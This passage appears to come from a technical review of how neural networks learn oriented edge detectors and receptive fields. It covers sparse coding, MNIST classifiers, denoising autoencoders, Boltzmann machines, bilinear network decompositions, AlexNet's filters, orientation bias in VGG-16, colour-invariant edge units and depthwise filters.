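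The pairwise correlations may also help learning, even though they contain no information about edges. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates the two kinds of information by generating images whose wave amplitudes and phases can vary independently. Learning from the phases was hard when all the waves had nearly equal amplitudes, but it became much faster when coarse waves were stronger than fine ones in the proportions found in natural images.

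### Oriented receptive fields and sparse codes

Sparse coding can produce oriented receptive fields, but a network can have either property without the other. Olshausen and Field's test with single pixels gave a sparse code with no oriented units. In *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012) reported the reverse, oriented units without a sparse code.

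Researchers trained 256 units on photographs with the BCM rule, named after Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro. Under this rule, a unit strengthens its weights when its response exceeds a moving threshold and weakens them when its response falls below it, without any influence from other units. Every unit learned parallel light and dark bars, but the units clustered around four orientations, and most were close to vertical. The 256 receptive fields contained only 99 independent patterns. Individually, the units looked like good oriented detectors, but together they represented most orientations outside those four poorly.

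Willmore and colleagues then divided each unit's response by a measure of the whole population's activity, which reduces learning about features that many units already detect. The units' preferred orientations covered a much wider range, and the number of independent patterns rose to 144 or 175, depending on the settings. When they rotated the photographs by 22.5 degrees, the receptive fields rotated too, so the preferred orientations came from the images, not the square pixel grid.

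"Sparse" can mean that each unit responds to few images (lifetime sparseness) or that few units respond to any one image (population sparseness). If 256 units all detected the same rare edge, each would have high lifetime sparseness, but they would all respond whenever the edge appeared. Bell and Sejnowski's kurtosis figures describe single units across many patches, so they measure lifetime sparseness.

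Oriented receptive fields don't necessarily make a code much more efficient. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) compared the oriented filters from independent component analysis with other filters that remove pairwise correlations. The oriented filters removed only about 3 per cent more redundancy than a randomly chosen set. Principal components rebuilt images more accurately from a limited number of bits. The large differences in kurtosis that Bell and Sejnowski found don't contradict this, because Eichhorn and colleagues warn that estimates based on kurtosis easily exaggerate the redundancy in images. Their result weakens the argument that the visual cortex has oriented cells because such cells reduce redundancy, but oriented units still emerge when a network learns to reduce it.

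A sparse code also differs from a local one because several units are active together, as they are for Földiák's images of bars. The code for a whole patch is therefore distributed, though far less so than one in which half the units are active. With five of 192 units active, about two billion combinations are possible.

These networks have too few units for a local code in which each edge has its own unit, as each bar can in the bars problem. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 positions, and 12 orientations at each position would make 3,072 different short edges, before counting differences in width and contrast. If an edge falls between the ones two units fit best, it has to activate both or leave an error in the reconstruction. More units would narrow these gaps. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more units than the images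 have dimensions, in which the basis functions necessarily overlap. The penalty on activity then favours the few units that fit an edge best, but a finite number of units still has to represent a continuous range of edges.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trace sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to analyse large networks, back to Olshausen and Field's algorithm. They apply the sparsity requirement to small groups of directions instead of single directions, so only a few groups are active at a time, but activity within a group can vary freely. One group could then represent an edge at a given place, and the pattern of activity within the group could represent the edge's exact orientation.

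## Fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits

Ingrosso and Goldt's network developed confined receptive fields from artificial images, but they noted that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification usually had not developed them. The best-known such task is classifying handwritten digits. The standard dataset, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale picture of one digit. Digits are made of strokes, and many introductions to neural networks say that the first hidden layer of a digit classifier detects short edges.

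### Edges, loops and digits

*But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from the online mathematics series 3Blue1Brown, illustrates this account with a network that has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each and ten outputs, one for each digit. Each unit in the first hidden layer might respond to a short edge at one place. Units in the second hidden layer would combine these edges into larger parts, such as a loop near the top or a long vertical line, and the output units would combine the parts into digits, such as a loop above a line into a 9.

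The lesson includes a hand-built first-layer unit of this kind, with weights like those of the vertical-line filter from the worked example, rotated 90 degrees. The network could therefore contain edge detectors, but the lesson presents them only as a hope and leaves open whether training produces them.

Sixteen units are also very few for detecting oriented edges across the whole image. If we divide the image into 16 squares of 7 by 7 pixels, detecting four orientations in each square would require 64 units. A layer of 16 could detect one orientation per square or use a coarse code.

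### What the trained network looked like

3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, from the same series, examines the network after training. The network classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly, and changes to the hidden layers raised this to about 98 per cent. But the weights from the pixels to the first hidden layer looked "almost random". They formed loose, blobby patterns, with none of the short edges that the earlier lesson had described.

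The network confidently classified an image of random noise as a 5. 3Blue1Brown attributes this to the training, which used only centred digits and a cost function that always rewarded confidence. The result is little evidence about whether the network detects edges, because a network with perfect edge detectors could be just as confident about noise if it was trained only on images of digits.

The evidence against edge detectors comes from looking at images of one network's weights, without measuring tuning curves. Units with irregular weights can still prefer an orientation by accident. Suppose a unit's weighted sums for lines through one point are 3, −2, 1 and −1 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. After a ReLU, the responses are 3, 0, 1 and 0, which gives an orientation selectivity index of 0.5. The weight images rule out a layer of units like the hand-built one, but they don't show that the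 units respond equally to all orientations.

### Why a classifier can do without edge detectors

A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, and shuffle each first-layer unit's starting weights to match, every sum and every change during training stay the same. The network learns exactly as well and ends up with the same weights in a different arrangement. Because the starting weights are random, their shuffled arrangement was as likely as the original. A receptive field confined to a small part of the image can therefore come only from the images and the task.

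Rumelhart and Zipser's pairs of bright pixels produced confined fields in this way partly because each unit's total weight was fixed, so a unit could strengthen some connections only by weakening others. The digit classifier has no such limit. Training increases the weight on a distant pixel if that slightly reduces the error, even when the unit already has large weights elsewhere.

The weights from pixels near the border add to the random appearance. Backpropagation changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so a weight from a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its random starting value. The digits are centred, so many border pixels are black in nearly all the images. When the input is noise, these pixels become bright and their untrained weights influence the answer, which may help explain the confident 5.

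High accuracy also does not require a layer of edge detectors. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a linear model, which has no hidden units, classifies about 90 per cent of MNIST digits correctly from their 784 pixels. A network with a few hundred hidden units reaches about 95 to 98 per cent, and convolutional networks exceed 99 per cent. An accuracy of 96 per cent is therefore compatible with many kinds of hidden unit.

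Training does not single out one kind of hidden unit either. Erhan and colleagues (2010) review experiments in which some networks started from random weights and others from weights first trained without labels. On MNIST, the error on the training images fell to nearly zero in both cases. Once a network classifies the training images correctly, little error remains to favour one set of weights over another.

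### Weight decay and noise

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If a pixel is always black, nothing opposes this shrinkage, so its weight falls towards zero and the random border disappears from the picture. But weight decay doesn't favour small receptive fields. It amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for a single weight of 1 and only 0.1 for ten weights of 0.1. If ten pixels carry the same information, the penalty favours using all of them.

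Another common method is to add noise to the input. In a linear model the two methods are equivalent. If a unit with weights w should produce the target t, and each pixel receives independent noise n with variance σ², the average squared error is

average of [w·(x + n) − t]² = (w·x − t)² + σ²Σwᵢ².

The last term is the weight-decay penalty. But in a network with nonlinear units, the equivalence holds only for very small amounts of noise, as Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) explain in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*.

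Vincent and colleagues compared added noise with weight decay in autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted image and is trained to reproduce the clean one. On 12 by 12 patches of natural images, 200 hidden units learned oriented, Gabor-like filters when the noise was strong enough. Without noise, none of the ten strengths of weight decay they tried, from 0.0001 to 1, produced such filters.

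They then trained denoising autoencoders on MNIST, erasing a fraction of the pixels in each image at random. Every network began with the same random weights, so they could compare the same unit at different levels of corruption. With no corruption, most units' weights looked random and a few formed small blobs. At 25 and 50 per cent corruption, many more units had a clear structure, including localized, oriented stroke detectors and detectors of larger parts such as loops. As corruption increased, a unit often seemed to change from a random pattern to a blob and then to a stroke at about the same position.

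Erasing pixels should have this effect because the network has to restore each missing pixel from others that usually have the same brightness, such as those along the same stroke. If 10 per cent of pixels are missing, the chance that two particular neighbours are both missing is 1 per cent. If half are missing, the network needs seven pixels to make the chance that all of them are missing about as low, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.8 per cent. A unit that pools evidence along a whole stroke therefore becomes more useful as more pixels are erased.

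The appearance of individual units had little effect on accuracy for ordinary digits. Vincent and colleagues used the autoencoders' weights as the starting point for classifiers with three hidden layers, then trained the classifiers with labels. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifiers misclassified.

| Test images | Autoencoders trained without corruption | Autoencoders trained with corruption |
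|---|---|---|
| Standard digits | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 9.53 |
| Digits on random noise | 11.28 | 10.30 |
| Digits on photographs | 23.00 | 16.68 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 51.93 | 43.76 |

For standard digits, the difference of 0.12 is smaller than the margin of error, about 0.23 for each figure. The benefit was much larger when the background was a photograph. The stroke detectors may have contributed to this larger benefit, but the corruption affected the training of all three hidden layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the detectors helped.

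### Learning to model the digits

To denoise digits, a network must learn how their pixels depend on one another, which classification largely doesn't require. A network can also learn these dependencies by modeling the probability of the images. Hinton (2002) did this in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of pixels, one layer of hidden units that are either on or off, and the same weights for signals in both directions.

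Each hidden unit turns on with a probability that depends on its weighted sum of the pixels. The active units then produce a reconstruction of the image, and the hidden units respond to that in turn. The weight between pixel i and unit j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨pᵢpⱼ⟩ for the image − ⟨pᵢpⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction),

where the p values are the probabilities that the pixel and the unit are on, ε is a small constant and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. The rule strengthens connections between pixels and units that are active together in real images, and weakens those between pixels and units that are active together in the reconstructions. The average change is zero when the two match.

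In one experiment, Hinton trained 100 hidden units on 800 images of the digit 2, each 16 by 16 pixels. Although every unit was connected to all 256 pixels, the receptive fields were "mostly quite local", or confined to one area of the image. Hinton doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that the parts of a handwritten 2 vary separately. The loop at the bottom can be large or small whatever the shape of the top, so a unit that changed both at once would often improve one while making the other worse.

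Some of these units had a bright region beside a dark one, like an edge detector, but Hinton argues that such a unit is "best understood as a local deformation of a template". Suppose the other active units would produce a 2 whose loop is slightly too tall. Turning on this unit removes the top of the loop and draws a line segment a little lower.

Each active unit adds its weight to a pixel's log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the pixel is on to the probability that it is off. If the other units give a pixel at the top of the loop log odds of 2, it is on with a probability of 0.88. A weight of −3 lowers the log odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27. For a pixel just below, with log odds of −2, a weight of +3 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73. Together, these changes move the stroke down. Since the weights are the same in both directions, the unit's projective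 field is identical to its receptive field, but its contribution is easier to understand as moving a stroke than as detecting an edge.

Hinton also trained 500 hidden units on 8,000 images of all ten digits. Some units looked like pieces of stroke, some like Gabor filters, and others had centre-surround fields. Training did not penalize activity, and about a third of the units were on for each image, so the code was distributed and not very sparse.

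A related experiment in the same paper used images similar to those in Plaut and Hinton's edge experiment, but its 40 units were trained to model the images instead of to give the edge's position. Some units came to look like edge detectors, while many others helped to locate one end of an edge. About half of the units were active for each image. Edge detectors may have appeared here and not in the 1987 network because the task was different, but the number and type of units also differed.

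### Blobs first, edges later

A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines in which each machine after the first learns from the hidden activity of the one before it. In *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) trained one with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units on MNIST. The first layer mainly learned blobs and small strokes. Edge detectors and digit shapes appeared in the deeper layers, and some units in the third layer had receptive fields that covered the whole image.

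This differs from the textbook order, in which edges come first, but a network can build edge detectors from blob detectors. A second-layer unit with a positive weight from one blob unit and a negative weight from its neighbour responds to a bright region beside a dark one.

Testolin and colleagues drew the deeper receptive fields by a similar calculation. For each second-layer unit, they multiplied each first-layer field by the weight connecting the two units and added up the results. They repeated the procedure for the third layer. Each picture is a weighted combination of many fields from the layer below and leaves out the nonlinear function between the layers, so an image that matches the picture may not be the one that activates the unit most strongly.

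Testolin and colleagues grouped similar fields with a clustering algorithm and inspected samples from each group, but they did not count the edge detectors or measure tuning curves. Many third-layer units had exactly the same field and seemed to contribute nothing distinctive, so a layer can have far fewer features than units.

### Strokes that belong to no single unit

All these methods look for a pattern in the weights of individual units. A classifier can also contain oriented patterns that appear only when one combines its units, and for one type of network it is possible to calculate these patterns exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear networks, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. The network's score for a digit is a weighted total of these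 products, which one can write as

score = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

Here x is the input to the layer and Q is a table with one number for each pair of inputs. The patterns vᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, and the eigenvalue λᵢ determines how strongly pattern vᵢ counts for or against the digit. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and together they give exactly the same score as the original hidden units.

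A unit that multiplies two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, is the simplest example:

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½[(x₁ − x₂)/√2]².

The first pattern responds when both pixels are bright, and the second, a minimal edge detector, responds when they differ. A different network could compute the two squares in separate hidden units, with output weights of ½ and −½. It would give every image the same score, and the decomposition would find the same two patterns, but only this network would have a unit for the edge. The decomposition therefore shows what a layer computes, but not what each of its units computes.

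On MNIST, Pearce and colleagues found that the network relied mostly on a few patterns. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns resembled Gabor filters and matched the top horizontal stroke at slightly different positions. The next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative patterns, such as an upward curve at the top right, provided evidence against a 5. Because each response is squared, a pattern responds equally to a stroke and to its photographic negative.

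Keeping only a handful of patterns for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The strongest pattern for each digit also changed little when Pearce and colleagues retrained the network from different starting weights. Its similarity to the earlier one was 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

When they looked for the most important distinction without choosing a digit in advance, they found one that separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, chiefly 5. A network trained only to name digits had thus learned to rely on the difference between vertical and horizontal lines, but this difference was a direction across all ten outputs and involved many hidden units.

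The decomposition also shows the problem with border pixels. Without added noise, some of the strongest patterns concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns to build a mask that changed only pixels active in fewer than 1 per cent of images. Adding the mask caused more errors than adding a scrambled version, so the network's answers depended on those weights.

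They tried several remedies:

| Change to training | Effect on the patterns |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the input | Less weight on border pixels, more digit-like patterns |
| Weight decay | Fewer important patterns, little change in their appearance |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Little effect |
| Shifting the digits by up to 7 pixels | Smoother patterns, with similar ones at several positions |

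Noise again affected the patterns' appearance much more than weight decay did. In the classifier it produced patterns more like whole digits, whereas in Vincent and colleagues' autoencoders it produced strokes. Noise seems to make networks learn patterns that combine many informative pixels, and the task determines whether those pixels form a stroke or a digit.

Pearce and colleagues report in one place that noise reduces the number of important patterns and in another that it increases that number. They also found that adding noise to the hidden activity had no measurable effect, perhaps because their networks were shallow. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier study of bilinear networks, however, reports that noise between the layers made the patterns easier to interpret.

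*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to a three-layer network trained on photographs of street numbers. The network classified about 85 per cent of the test images correctly, and its decomposition contained edge detectors and rough digit shapes. As in the single-layer networks, the edge detectors were patterns calculated from the weights of many units. Removing about 70 per cent of the internal dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

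## The first layers of convolutional image classifiers

Most fully connected digit classifiers lack oriented detectors in their first layer, but convolutional networks that classify photographs usually have them. The best-known example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection to choose among 1,000 categories of object. In that year's ImageNet competition, a combination of several such networks left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

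### AlexNet's 96 filters

The first of AlexNet's five convolutional layers has 96 filters. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and has separate weights for red, green and blue, for a total of 363 weights. The weights started at small random values. After training, some filters had striped patterns, with many orientations and stripe widths, and others had blobs of colour. The training labels named objects such as leopards and cherries and contained no information about edges.

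The evidence comes from pictures of the weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not count the oriented filters or measure tuning curves.

The network was too large for one graphics processor, so each of two processors held half of the channels, and they exchanged signals only at certain layers. As a result, the filters on one processor became mostly insensitive to colour, and those on the other became mostly colour-specific. This happened in every run, whatever the starting weights, although which processor developed which kind could vary. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, compares the division to the partial separation of colour and edges in the visual cortex.

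### What small, shared filters contribute

Designers choose the small size of the filters before training, and this size makes oriented patterns more useful because most outlines are nearly straight at that scale. For example, an outline with a radius of 50 pixels departs from a straight line by only about 0.3 pixels over half the width of an AlexNet filter.

Sharing the weights gives each filter far more examples to learn from. The network applies each filter at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, four pixels apart, and backpropagation adds up the weight changes from all of them. A vertical edge anywhere in a photograph can therefore affect the same 363 weights. In one pass through the training images, each filter is applied to about 3.6 billion patches.

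| First layer with 290,400 units | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every unit connected to the whole image | About 44 billion |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | About 105 million |
| Small filters, shared weights | 34,848 |

Even the second design would need more weights than all of AlexNet, which has about 60 million. The third design assumes that nearby pixels depend on one another and that the statistics of images are the same at every position. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe these assumptions as "mostly correct". Shuffling the pixels of the images would scatter each edge over many patches, which would make learning harder for a convolutional network but not for a fully connected one.

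The design does not guarantee oriented filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained without labels, using categories formed by grouping the network's own outputs. When it was trained on ordinary colour images, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. The filters acted like edge detectors when the researchers passed the images through a Sobel filter before training, but that hand-designed filter, which measures changes in brightness, had already extracted the edges. The oriented filters in the original AlexNet therefore depended on the training task as well as on the use of small, shared filters.

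### Channels and their copies

In a convolutional network, "a unit that detects a vertical edge" can mean a whole channel or a single copy of its filter at one location. All the copies in a channel detect the same orientation, each at a different location in the image. In slides about AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues count each copy as a hidden neuron, so the 96 filters in the first layer give 290,400 units.

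A pooling layer then makes the location less precise by taking the largest response in each 3 by 3 block of copies, with blocks centred two copies apart. This leaves 27 by 27 values for each channel, spaced eight pixels apart, each depending on a region 19 pixels wide. A value can stay the same while an edge moves a few pixels, much as a complex cell's response does.

In an ablation, switching off one copy removes the detector at one position in the image, while switching off the channel removes it at every position.

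### Photographs at three angles

Pictures of filters don't show how the training images affect which orientations the filters prefer. Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than oblique ones, and people and many animals are best at noticing small changes in orientation near vertical and horizontal. *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) tested whether the training images alone could produce a similar bias in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

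Henderson and Serences prepared upright, 22.5-degree and 45-degree rotated versions of the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. They applied a round mask with a soft edge to remove the photographs' straight borders, which would have added long lines. They also left out the random mirroring and resizing usually used in training, and measured the images with Gabor filters to confirm that the most common orientations had rotated too. They trained four networks with different starting weights on each version, and compared them with four untrained networks and a VGG-16 that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs.

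Henderson and Serences made their test images from photographs. They rotated each photograph by a random amount, converted it to greyscale, filtered it to keep a range of orientations about 11.5 degrees wide, and randomised the phases of the remaining waves. The results looked like irregular stripes. Each of the four sets contained 48 images at each of 180 orientations, spaced one degree apart.

For every unit, they averaged the responses at each orientation and fitted a bell-shaped curve that wraps around the circle of orientations:

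response = baseline + amplitude × bell(θ; u, k).

The centre u is the unit's preferred orientation, and a larger k means a narrower curve. The analysis excludes the roughly 30 per cent of units that the curve fitted poorly. Each copy of a channel counts as a separate unit, so a single filter in an early layer can contribute thousands of similar tuning curves.

They also calculated how well each layer distinguishes small changes in orientation, using a quantity called Fisher information. For one unit it is

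(slope of the tuning curve)² / (variance of the response).

Suppose a unit's average response is 3.0 at an orientation of 8 degrees and 3.4 at 12 degrees, with a variance of 0.5. The slope is 0.1 per degree, so the Fisher information at 10 degrees is 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02. At the peak of the tuning curve, a small change in orientation hardly changes the response, so the slope and the Fisher information are both zero. Henderson and Serences added up the Fisher information of all the units in a layer.

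In the networks trained on upright images, the middle and deep layers had a surplus of units tuned to vertical and horizontal, and the most narrowly tuned units were generally among them. In the networks trained on rotated images, the surplus, the narrow tuning and the peaks in Fisher information all moved to the orientations most common in those images. The untrained networks had no surplus of units at any of these orientations. Their deepest layers had slightly more Fisher information near vertical and horizontal, perhaps because pixels and filters are square, but this bias was at least five times as large in the networks trained on upright images.

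The pixel grid had the same orientation throughout, so it cannot explain a bias that rotates with the photographs. Willmore and colleagues had used the same control when they rotated the photographs for their network trained without labels. In the classifier, this control shows that the images affect both which orientations the units prefer and how sharply they are tuned.

The result is weaker for the first layer. With the main test images, the first four to six layers showed little or no bias. But when Henderson and Serences used fine gratings, with one cycle every four pixels, a fairly large share of first-layer units in the network trained by others responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal gratings, and the share was similar in deeper layers. VGG-16's first filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, and the main test images consisted largely of much broader stripes, which look almost uniform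 in such a small patch. The apparent growth of the bias with depth may therefore depend partly on the test images.

### Detecting an orientation and measuring it

In the deep layers of the upright-trained networks, Fisher information peaked about five degrees to either side of vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations, and dipped in between. This fits the tuning curves, because many of them are narrow and centred on vertical, where their slope is zero.

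The theory of efficient coding predicts a different pattern. If a network maximises the information its responses carry about orientation, Fisher information should be proportional to the square of how common each orientation is in the images, so it should peak at the most common orientation. Henderson and Serences suggest that the classifier may instead benefit from units that detect a common orientation without measuring it precisely.

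The bias was already strong after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps, before accuracy levelled off, and later declined somewhat. This timing is compatible with the bias helping classification, but the rise and the decline could also result from the network learning the statistics of its training images more accurately. Henderson and Serences did not switch off the narrowly tuned units to see which errors followed.

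### Kittens raised with vertical and horizontal lines

The experiment has a famous predecessor in kittens. Helmut Hirsch and Nico Spinelli raised kittens that saw only vertical lines with one eye and only horizontal lines with the other, and described the results in papers published in 1970 and 1971. The elongated receptive fields they later found in the visual cortex were vertical or horizontal, with none at oblique angles in the first report. Each cell with such a field responded only through the eye that had seen lines of the same orientation.

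Because each kitten had both kinds of experience, a general difference between animals could not explain the result. Henderson and Serences used a similar control, giving different images to networks of the same design. However, the kittens were deprived of most orientations, while the networks saw all of them in unequal proportions.

Kittens also don't begin with random connections. If many of their cells prefer a particular orientation from the start, selective experience could either change those preferences or make cells stop responding when their preferred lines never appear. Either way, the cells that still respond would have the same distribution of preferred orientations. The networks' units started with random weights and acquired the bias during training, so inherited tuning cannot explain it.

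The animal evidence suggests that some of the bias is inherited. According to Henderson and Serences, animals raised seeing only diagonal lines keep some cells tuned to vertical and horizontal, and animals raised in darkness can have an even larger surplus of such cells. In mice and ferrets, visual experience seems to make the distribution of preferred orientations more even. So the network experiment shows that experience can be enough to produce the bias, but not that it is the main cause in animals.

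### Edges of any colour

Henderson and Serences tested their networks with grey images, so they could not measure how much a unit's response depends on colour. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) argue that this dependence is strong enough to cast doubt on the usual description of the first layer. They define an edge detector more strictly, as a unit that detects an edge whatever the colours on either side.

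No single unit in the first layer can perfectly distinguish edges from random noise. Take a patch with values between 0 and 1, and its negative, in which each value p becomes 1 − p. For any unit, the weighted sums for the two patches add up to T, the total of the unit's weights, so at least one sum is no greater than T/2 and at least one is no smaller. If colours are random, the negative of an edge is an equally likely edge, and the negative of random noise is equally likely noise. A unit that responds to every edge must therefore have a threshold no greater than T/2, which means it also responds to some noise.

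Suppose the unit fires when its sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is T/2 or higher, the unit misses at least half of the edges. If the threshold is lower, the unit fires for at least half of the noise patterns. The unit can therefore correctly classify at most 75 per cent of an equal mixture of edges and noise.

In Le and Kayal's simulation, a single unit trained to separate diagonal edges from noise stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, while a small network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9 per cent. They then tested a trained VGG-16 on edges in random colours, choosing the best threshold for each unit. They describe this network as trained on ImageNet in one place and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs, in another. The best unit in the first layer reached 56 per cent. In the second layer the best scores were 60 to 63 per cent, depending on the angle,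 and in the third they were 87 to 98 per cent. Some third-layer units had clear preferred orientations, but many did not.

The vertical-line filter from the worked example would fail this demanding test, because a dark line on a bright ground gives a sum of −6 instead of 6. Many simple cells in the cat's cortex would have similar trouble, since their receptive fields have separate regions for light and dark. The result therefore shows that each oriented detector in the first layer detects edges with particular colours or a particular bright side, and that later layers have to combine several to detect an edge in general. It doesn't show that the first layer lacks oriented detectors.

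Le and Kayal saw this division in the weights of another network. One filter matched a 45-degree edge between deep orange and light blue, while another matched the same edge between light orange and deep blue. The first layer therefore uses several units to detect a 45-degree edge of any color at a given location, though one unit may be enough to detect the edge between deep orange and light blue.

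They also designed a first-layer unit that ignores these differences:

output = Σ α_c |w·(p_c − average of p_c)| + b.

Here p_c is the patch in colour c, w is a pattern of weights shared by all three colours, α_c is the importance of each colour and b is the bias. Subtracting the average removes the overall brightness, and taking the absolute value makes the direction of the change irrelevant. Because |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), a later layer in an ordinary network can obtain the same result from pairs of ReLU units with opposite filters.

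The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a smaller VGG-type network classified correctly. "Colour-shifted" images have altered colours but nearly the same shapes.

| First layer and training | Ordinary images | Negatives | Colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard units | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
| Edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| Standard units, trained with colour shifts | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
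| Edge units, trained with colour shifts | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.4 |

The standard network relied heavily on colour and brightness, although most of its accuracy on ordinary images was achievable without them. The edge units replaced poor edge detectors, but they also kept absolute colour from reaching any later layer. They did well on negatives largely because they take an absolute value, which is the same for a patch and its negative. They did not always separate edges from noise better than the second layer of a standard network, but their response was steadier when the colours changed.

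### Blob and edge shapes in deeper layers

In a standard convolutional network, individual filters beyond the first layer are hard to interpret. Each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, for example, has a different 5 by 5 pattern for each of the 48 channels it receives. Many newer networks instead use *depthwise* filters, each of which detects a spatial pattern in a single channel, and a separate set of weights then mixes the channels at each position. With 96 channels and 7 by 7 filters, this reduces the number of weights from 451,584 to 13,920. Each channel also has only one small filter, which researchers can view as an image at any depth.

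Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million depthwise filters of each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter into a single number between 0 and 1, then examined the shapes that different numbers produced. Ten shapes recurred in the larger filters:

- a bright or dark spot with a surround of the opposite sign;
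- a bright or dark cross;
- the first derivative of a spot, across or down the patch, with either sign, which resembles a vertical or horizontal edge detector;
- the second derivative, with either sign, which resembles a line detector.

These shapes matched 95 per cent of the filters in one version of the network ConvNeXt and more than 97 per cent in a version of its successor. For other designs, the share ranged from 57 to about 81 per cent. The criterion was fairly loose, however. Babaiee and colleagues counted a 7 by 7 filter as a match if its similarity to a standard shape was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. At that limit, the shape accounts for only about half of the filter's squared weights once the average weight is subtracted.

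Spots were the most common filter shape in ConvNeXt V2, followed by crosses and edges, and lines were the rarest. Crosses became more common with depth and made up almost all of the recognised filters in the last convolutional layer. Babaiee and colleagues could not explain the crosses.

They left the first layer out of the analysis because it learns Gabor-like filters, as AlexNet's does. The deeper edge shapes are less varied than those in AlexNet, and the named groups contain only vertical and horizontal ones. Two such filters can still be enough to find an oblique edge, because the derivative of an image in any direction θ is

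cos θ × (derivative across) + sin θ × (derivative down).

If two channels carry similar signals and have these two filters, later weights can combine their outputs to detect an edge at any angle, even if no filter has that orientation.

A depthwise filter with an edge shape may not detect edges in the photograph, because its input is a map of another channel's activity. If that channel responds to fur, the filter responds where fur begins or ends, which may not coincide with a sharp change in brightness.

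Orientation tuning also means something different in the deeper layers of standard networks. When Tripp rotated pictures of a shoe, a banana and other objects, most units in the second-to-last layer of AlexNet had tuning curves with several peaks. These units respond to several views of an object, so a single preferred angle would describe them poorly.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues extended the analysis to other datasets and kinds of image. They argue that depthwise filters in deep layers remain general, contrary to the common view that filters become specialised for particular categories. Their claim is about the filters' spatial patterns, so the weights that mix channels could still become specialised.

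### Fixed filters and random filters

If so few shapes recur, a network might not need to learn its spatial filters. In *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) replaced thousands of trained filters with the closest rescaled versions of a small set, and accuracy fell only slightly. They also trained a network whose depthwise filters were fixed from the start as copies of eight patterns, and its accuracy on ImageNet was almost as high as usual. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaces the learned patterns with smooth bell-shaped functions and their derivatives, calculated from a formula, with results that were again almost as good.

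The exact weights therefore matter little, as long as the set includes suitable shapes. But those eight patterns came from trained networks, so the experiments don't show that arbitrary filters would work as well.

Random filters do give tuned responses. In 2011 Andrew Saxe and colleagues explained why, for networks that apply a filter at every position and pool the squared responses. If the image wraps around at its borders, the pooled response to a grating is proportional to

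|ŵ(f)|²,

where ŵ(f) is the strength with which the filter w contains a wave of the grating's frequency and orientation, f. Any filter contains some waves more strongly than others, even if its weights are random. The pooled unit therefore has a preferred orientation and stripe width, and it responds equally wherever the stripes fall. A tuning curve alone is thus poor evidence that a convolutional network has learned to detect lines. Stronger evidence comes from clean stripes in the weights, or from a surplus that follows the training images, as in the rotation experiment.

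Random filters can also support fairly good classification. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues tested networks with two convolutional stages on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. With fixed random filters and a trained final classifier, accuracy was almost 63 per cent, provided that the network had suitable nonlinear functions and pooling. Training the filters as well raised it to just over 65 per cent. The test used only about 30 labelled images per category, compared with more than 1,000 in ImageNet, so there was little data for improving the filters.

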